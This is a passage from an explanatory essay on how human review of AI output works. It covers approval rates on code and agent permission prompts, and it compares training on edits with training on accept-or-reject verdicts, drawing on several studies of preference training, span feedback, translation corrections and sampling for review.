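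The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could still comment as before, but they did so on a smaller share of the code. The model of reviewers with a queue of waiting tasks predicts something similar, because people become more selective when their attention is scarce.

Some of this may have been sensible, since AI reviewers may have caught the obvious problems first and left people with less to say. Reviewers also did not appear to approve AI code with less scrutiny than other code. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. The concern is the volume of code, because pull requests that received a human comment remained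 slow to finish, and the company kept up mainly by sending fewer requests through that kind of review.

The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) also fell slightly. The merge rate doesn't establish that less human review did no harm, because it records reviewers' decisions and can't show whether those decisions were good. If reviewers became more lenient, they might merge the same share of worse code.

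Reverts come closer to measuring quality because they happen after approval, but they only count errors that somebody notices and decides to undo rather than repair. Suppose a company merges 1,000 requests, 40 of them faulty, and its developers notice and revert half of the faulty ones. That is 20 reverts, a rate of 2%. Later it merges 3,100 requests, 248 of them faulty. Because fewer people now read the code, they notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones, or 62. The revert rate is still 2%, although the share of faulty requests has risen from 4% to 8% and the number left in place from 20 to 186.

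He and colleagues warn that reverts and follow-up fixes miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems, and they interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also checked whether developers fixed more bugs after merging AI-written code, and found no increase beyond a general rise in activity. But they counted any bug fix by the same author in the same project, and developers opened one within a week of 45.5% of merged requests, so many of those fixes must have been unrelated. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a much stricter test and found a difference between agents and people, though in other projects and with older agents.

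### Yes-or-no permission prompts

A pull request usually arrives when the work is finished, but many coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before they run a command or change a file. The developer can often only allow or refuse the action, so this is accept-or-reject review applied to individual actions. A team can revert a bad pull request, but it may not be able to recover data that an approved command has deleted.

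A developer who allows 95% of these requests may be careful or careless. The approval rate is

(1 − b) × (1 − o) + b × u

where b is the share of proposed actions that are bad, o is the overcorrection rate and u is the undercorrection rate. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those, so o and u are both 0 and the approval rate is 95%. Another developer pays no attention and refuses one prompt in 20 at random. Now o is 5% and u is 95%, and the approval rate is again 95%. Over 1,000 prompts, the first developer allows none of the 50 bad actions, while the second allows about 47.

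A higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean worse review. If only one proposal in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. So an approval rate is useful only alongside an independent estimate of how many proposals were bad, which is rarely available for commands people approve in a second or two.

Repeated prompts can also cause habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. After many harmless commands, a developer may click "allow" before reading the next one. The growing number of silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied could reflect the same habit, but could equally come from a heavier workload or trust in the AI reviewers. Faster clicking doesn't prove habituation either, because experienced developers recognise harmless commands more quickly than beginners.

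An edit option would help with some bad proposals. If an agent proposes deleting a temporary folder but gives the wrong folder name, the developer could correct the name instead of refusing and explaining the problem. The option wouldn't help a developer who didn't read the name.

A company could measure attention better by adapting Duolingo's test with invented cheating alerts. It could occasionally insert a harmful-looking command into a test environment, where the command can do no damage, and record whether the developer refuses it. If developers refused nine out of ten of these commands in their first hour but only five out of ten in their fourth, that would be much stronger evidence of habituation than any approval rate, although the company would still have to rule out tiredness.

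## Training experiments that compare edits with verdicts

A company can use its records of approvals, rejections and edits to train the next version of its model. If training on edits improves the model more than training on verdicts does, editing might be worth offering even when it leaves as many errors in current letters as accept-or-reject review.

### How much a verdict and an edit record

A verdict has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when one value is much more common. If reviewers approve a share p of drafts, each verdict carries an average of

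−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. At 90% approvals this is 0.47 bits, because anyone could have guessed most of the verdicts in advance. An edit also shows where the output failed and what replaced it. Picking out one word in a 200-word letter takes up to 7.6 bits (log₂ 200), before counting the new word.

Edits contain more information than accept-or-reject verdicts, but they don't necessarily make better training data. If an employee corrects the amount in a compensation letter and also rewrites the opening to sound warmer, most of the information in the edit is about tone. Some of the information in an edit may also be wrong, and the training method may make poor use of what is correct.

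Binary review can also produce a *preference pair*, meaning two outputs for the same request, one marked as better. This happens when the model writes a second draft after a rejection and the employee approves it. An edit produces such a pair too, but its two versions differ only where the employee changed something. A second draft may differ from the first in every sentence, so the pair doesn't show whether the amount or the greeting caused the rejection.

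### Three ways to train on an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways of using the same edit. Let x be the request, y the AI's draft and y′ the user's final version. The model being trained writes y with probability π(y | x), and the model that wrote the draft does so with probability π₀(y | x).

The simplest method is to imitate the edited text. Training raises the average of

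log π(y′ | x)

over all the edits. The draft plays no part in this formula. Every word of the final letter counts as a good example, including any wrong word the employee overlooked.

Another method treats the edited text as preferable to the draft. With a common technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO), training raises the average of

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

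where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The formula rewards the model for making the edited text more likely relative to the draft. It assumes only that the edit was an improvement, so it suits users who fix part of a draft and leave the rest. If the user changes nothing, y and y′ are the same, the difference is always zero, and the model learns nothing from the approval.

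The remaining method treats edit distance as a cost. A second model, f, learns to predict how much users will change a text, by minimising the average of

(f(x, y) − edit distance)²

Training then pushes the main model towards texts with a low value of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where the second term discourages it from drifting too far from the original model. (Misra and colleagues analyse a cautious version, which assumes the highest cost consistent with the data.) An unchanged approval now counts as a perfect score. The method also inherits the weakness of edit distance as a measure, because it gives the model far more reason to improve the tone of its openings than to get one amount right.

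### What the theory assumes about users

To compare these methods, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns y into y′, and π* the ideal model. Their "balance equation" is

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the ideal model is four times as likely to offer £100 as £300, users must be four times as likely to change £300 to £100 as £100 to £300. Misra and colleagues also assume that users have at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft straight into the best response.

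Edited texts are therefore closer to the ideal than drafts are, with at most 1 − γ times the original gap. For example, if the drafts' probabilities differ from the ideal by 40% in total and γ is one half, the edited texts' probabilities differ by at most 20%. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly can still have that 20% gap, however many edits it learns from. To halve the gap again, the company would have to collect new edits on the new model's drafts.

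Under the same assumption, preference training can get as close to the ideal as the company likes, provided there are enough edits and the drafts cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. Learning from how much editing each draft needs doesn't require the balance equation. It works best when the amount of editing is easy to predict and the original model already writes good responses fairly often.

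The weak point is that Misra and colleagues define "ideal" by expected edit distance, so the best letter is broadly the one that users change least. If no employee ever notices that a letter lacks the condition about the original receipt, the omission doesn't increase the edit distance. Misra and colleagues expect reasonable edits because users have a stake in the result. That is a good reason to trust deliberate corrections, but it doesn't help with errors users fail to see.

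### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues took their test tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In these tasks, an AI summarises documents or writes emails for a user whose preferences it doesn't know. The preferences depend on the document's source. For example, the user wants Wikipedia pages summarised in brief bullet points and research papers in the style of a tweet, with emojis.

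GPT-4 acted as the user. It first judged whether a text met the hidden preference, and edited the text only if it did not. Gao and colleagues added the judging step because GPT-4 always made changes when asked only to edit, even if the text already met the preference.

Their own method doesn't retrain the model. After each substantial edit, the model describes in words what the user seems to want, and the method adds the descriptions from similar past documents to later requests. This reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Users can read and correct these descriptions, which they can't do with a retrained model. Three people also edited a small set of summaries. They left unchanged 60% of those from this method and 77% of those from an AI that was given the preferences. These people had the preferences in front of them, so the test is weak evidence of how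 people edit for their own purposes.

Misra and colleagues retrained a model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. A thorough version of this user applied every hidden preference, and a partial version applied only a random selection. The table shows how much the thorough user then edited 200 new drafts, measured as edit distance divided by the length of the draft. Values can exceed 1 because a user can add more words than the draft contained.

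| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edit to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both formulas together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

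Imitation worked much better for summaries when the edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. When the edits were partial, preference training did better than imitation, but with thorough edits to summaries it produced a model whose output needed more editing than the untrained model's.

DPO has a known weakness that may explain this failure. Its formula depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the two texts, so a model can improve its score while becoming less likely to write either. Suppose training makes the edited text about 150 times less likely and the draft about 3,000 times less likely. The gap has widened in favor of the edited text, but the lost probability has moved to other text that nobody has checked. Misra and colleagues report that their preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, though they cut off long repetitions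 from every model's output before measuring. Adding the imitation formula rewards the model for writing the edited text, which may be why the combination did so well on summaries. On emails with partial edits, however, the combination was hardly better than no training.

The switching method tries each trained model, then favours those whose texts users change least. It had the smallest worst-case shortfall across the four settings, but its lead over the combined formula was far too small to matter.

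Misra and colleagues analysed learning from cost but didn't run it, because it was hard to implement. They didn't train any model on approvals and rejections, so their results compare different ways of using edits but don't show how edits compare with verdicts. The hidden preferences were mostly about style, so a model could have done well in this test even if every amount of money it wrote was wrong.

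### Marking faults for the model to rewrite

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing what people should be asked to do. Annotators saw two long AI answers to a question about a document. They either just chose the better answer or also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. When they marked passages, the model that had written the answer then rewrote the disliked ones one at a time, from first to last.

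The fuller method took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better answer. CH-Wang and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the results, and human judges compared the models' answers to new questions. Elo scores turn such comparisons into a ranking.

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Imitating the finished rewrites | 1377 |
| Annotators' choice between two answers | 1465 |
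| Original against first rewrite | 1525 |
| Original against finished rewrite | 1612 |
| Each rewrite against the one before, same number of pairs | 1620 |
| Each rewrite against the one before, all pairs | 1634 |

The higher-scoring model leads by 169 points (1634 to 1465), which means that judges should prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is 4 to 247 points, equivalent to being preferred about 51% to 81% of the time, so the true advantage could be small. An AI judge that compared many more answers also clearly favoured the rewrites.

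The fuller method yields about ten times as many pairs from each pair of answers, but CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs. Training on all 1,303 steps scored only 14 points more than training on 277 of them, a difference that could easily be chance. The benefit seems to have come from the kind of pair, in which one text is a targeted improvement on the other, rather than from the number of pairs.

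Imitating the rewrites didn't help. There were only 277 of them, and the model had written them itself. The small difference that makes an edit informative can also make it hard to train on. DPO sometimes broke down completely on pairs that differed by a single rewrite, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant designed for very similar texts.

This experiment is good evidence for asking reviewers what is wrong, but it didn't compare editing with accept-or-reject review. The annotators didn't write the corrections, and nobody checked that each rewrite fixed the fault. They were closer to an employee who sends a letter back with notes. In the baseline, annotators also had to read two answers to choose between them. A reviewer who approves or rejects a single letter reads only that letter, so marking faults could add more than 9% to the review time.

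### Corrections and markings in translation

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) measured both how much effort corrections took and what a translation model learned from them. Ten people, mostly translation students, worked on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. They corrected some sentences and only marked the wrong words in others. Correcting took about five times as long as marking and roughly 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. Everyone corrected first and marked later, so practice may explain some of the difference in time, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

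Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation model further on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. They measured the number of edits, relative to length, that its new translations would need to match a reference translation.

| Further training | Edits needed |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6% |
| All corrections | 57.4% |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9% |
| Markings | 57.4% |
| Random markings | 58.1% |

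On this measure, markings trained the model as well as corrections did and took about a fifth of the time to produce. Markings did better than corrections in the row with a fifth of the corrections, which is the fairer comparison for a company with a fixed number of hours. All the gains are small, though, and random markings produced nearly half as much improvement, probably because training on any text from the talks helps.

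In another test, Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the feedback on each corrected sentence with a single score, based on the share of words corrected. The model did exactly as well on all three quality measures as it had with the full corrections. This would be strong evidence that a model can learn as much from a simple verdict as from an edit, provided the model was trained on its own output in this test. But the published formula gives the most weight to sentences with the most corrections, which would be an odd way to train a model on its own mistakes, so it may have kept learning from the corrected text. If so, the test shows only that weighting the sentences made no difference.

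Markings can't show everything an edit can. The participants couldn't mark a missing word or a wrong word order. Similarly, an employee who could only highlight faults in a letter couldn't point out the missing receipt condition, unless the interface had a separate place to note omissions.

### Missed errors become examples

So far, the comparisons have treated the reviewer's changes as improvements and barely covered the errors reviewers miss. Suppose a company's model drafts 100 letters, 40 of them flawed. Reviewers notice an error in 16 of the flawed letters and miss the other 24. If they leave all the correct letters alone, they approve 84 letters unchanged, and 24 of these, or 29%, are false endorsements.

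Missing 24 of 40 errors is an undercorrection rate of 60%. That is plausible for errors that require specialist knowledge, since participants in the experiment on greenhouse-gas figures missed a larger share. Binary review would produce the same 84 approvals, with the same 24 errors among them.

Editing adds 16 changed letters to the training examples. If every change is complete, 24 of the 100 final letters contain errors, so the examples are slightly better than the 84 approvals alone. But when a reviewer fixes only some of a letter's errors, the rest enter the training examples as if they were correct. If 5 or more of the 16 edited letters keep another error, at least 29 of the 100 examples are wrong, a higher share than among the approvals alone. Kreutzer and colleagues found errors like these in their corrected translations. In one sentence, the machine had changed the name of a program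 from "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the wrong name remained after correction. They call this the "telephone game" effect, in which an error of meaning survives because more obvious faults elsewhere in the sentence draw the corrector's attention.

The harm depends on how the company uses the edits. Imitation trains the model to repeat the leftover errors, and learning from cost treats the 24 overlooked letters as perfect. Preference training is less affected because it learns nothing from unchanged approvals, and an error left in an edited letter appears in both the draft and the edited version, so it mostly cancels out. But this also means the model learns nothing about the 24 errors nobody noticed.

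More data doesn't solve the problem if reviewers keep missing the same kinds of error. Suppose training removes the 16 errors that reviewers noticed and leaves the 24 they missed. The same reviewers would then approve all of the next 100 drafts, raising the approval rate from 84% to 100%, even though 24 of the letters would still be wrong. Scoring the new model against approved letters wouldn't reveal these errors either.

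### Edits that aren't corrections

Other edits change text that was already right. Kreutzer and colleagues' participants left 26% of sentences untouched when marking errors, but only 0.3% when correcting translations of similar quality. Some of the gap arises because markings can't record omissions, but the researchers also found participants rewriting sentences that were accurate and fluent.

In the example of 100 letters, suppose employees also adjust the tone of 30 correct drafts. Of the company's 46 edits, 30 (65%) now have nothing to do with errors. In preference training, each of those 30 marks a correct letter as the worse of two versions. The model still learns something useful if the employees share the company's idea of good tone. But if each employee follows personal habits, the model gets contradictory examples of greetings, which may outweigh the few corrections about money.

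Paid editors have the same tendency. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of human edits to 14,461 AI responses. Three to five people commented on each response, and someone from a separate group then edited it according to those comments. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened the responses by an average of 122 characters, whereas the reworked edits lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing. An employee who doubts a sentence in a letter can likewise delete it instead of checking the facts, and a model that learns from such edits will leave out information customers need.

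Wang and colleagues paired each bad edit with its reworked version, which also helped with their editing model's tendency to leave responses unchanged. When the model learned only by imitation, it returned about 30% of responses unedited, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. This was probably because human editors keep most of the text. If an editor changes 2 words out of 200, a model that copies the original gets 99% of the words right.

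The researchers then trained a scoring model to rate good edits above both bad edits and no edit, and used its scores to train the editing model further. The copying stopped, but the system's score on a benchmark of difficult requests barely changed (from 86.4 to 87.0, give or take about 1.5). A version trained on the same edits without the comments scored 84.5 on that benchmark but did better on easy requests. Training on the reasons for edits may therefore help most when the task is hard.

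Asking for a reason is a quick way to separate corrections from matters of taste. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators ticked nearly four reasons for each marked passage, yet the whole procedure added only 36 seconds per pair. A drafting tool could offer three buttons, such as "wrong", "missing" and "style", and the company could train on each kind of edit separately. Hurried employees might always press the nearest button, so someone would have to check a sample of the labels.

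### Outputs that never reach an editor

A company's training data also depends on which outputs it records. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most people had rated perfect, because they needed no editing, and those rated not helpful at all, because they needed complete rewriting. This is sensible for teaching a model to edit, but it leaves the worst responses out of the edited examples. A log that keeps edited drafts but not discarded ones has the same gap.

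When nobody can review every output, the company also has to choose which ones to send to an editor. Mirrokni and colleagues work out the best rule for finding the ones an editor would change. Let η be the probability that the editor would change an output, and c the cost of having it checked. The company should send the output if

η > α + βc

where α and β depend on the budget and on how many needless checks the company will accept. With α at 0.3, β at 0.02 and cost in minutes, a letter that takes 5 minutes to check should go to the editor if it has more than a 40% chance of needing a change. One that takes 20 minutes needs more than a 70% chance.

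In practice, nobody knows η, and the editor checks only the outputs that the company sends. Mirrokni and colleagues' program estimates η from those checks and raises α when too many of the checked outputs are fine. They tested it on answers by Llama 3.3 70B to four sets of exam-style and factual questions, and let the editor check at most half of the answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each method sent to the editor.

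| Questions | Learned estimate | Llama chooses directly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 78% | 62% |
| Academic and professional subjects | 70% | 24% |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects | 41% | 22% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 31% |

The learned estimate found more errors in every set, but it missed between 22% and 59% of them. The benchmark's answer key took the place of an editor who never overlooks an error. A human auditor agreed with the key on 96.5% of 200 answers, but the auditor could see the reference answers. If employees were the editors, a letter with an error they overlooked would count as a needless check, and the program would learn to send fewer letters like it. Mirrokni and colleagues also didn't test whether the edits they found would improve a model.

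A company can limit this blind spot by sending some outputs to the editor at random, whatever their estimated risk. If the editor changes 5 out of 20 randomly chosen letters that the program would have skipped, the program is missing many letters that need changes. Random selection also lets the company correct for the uneven mix in its training data, for example by counting a letter ten times if it had a 1 in 10 chance of being selected. The company can't make this correction for letters that had no chance of being selected.

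### Checking the labels with a second reviewer

Random selection doesn't help if the editor can't recognise the error, but a second reviewer might. Suppose another employee reads the 84 letters that the first reviewers approved unchanged, and also catches 40% of the errors. If the second reviewer misses errors independently of the first reviewers, they find about 10 of the remaining 24, and the share of false endorsements falls from 29% to 19%. If the second reviewer hasn't heard of the receipt condition either, they spend hours reading the letters without finding any errors.

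How the company combines reviewers' opinions also matters. Wang and colleagues kept the comments of the three reviewers who agreed most about each response, because they found that outliers tended to be mistaken. This rule works when most mistakes are careless ratings, but it does harm when an error is hard to see, because it can discard the only correct version, such as the one edited origami description with the correct angle.

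When reviewers disagree, someone should therefore check the source instead of counting votes. Doing this for every letter would cost a company too much, but it can use a sample to estimate how many unchanged approvals are wrong. If an expert checks 100 letters, chosen at random from a large set of unchanged approvals, against the guidelines and finds 29 wrong, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. The company could then keep the checked letters out of training and use them to test the next model, since the expert's corrections don't depend on what the first reviewer noticed.
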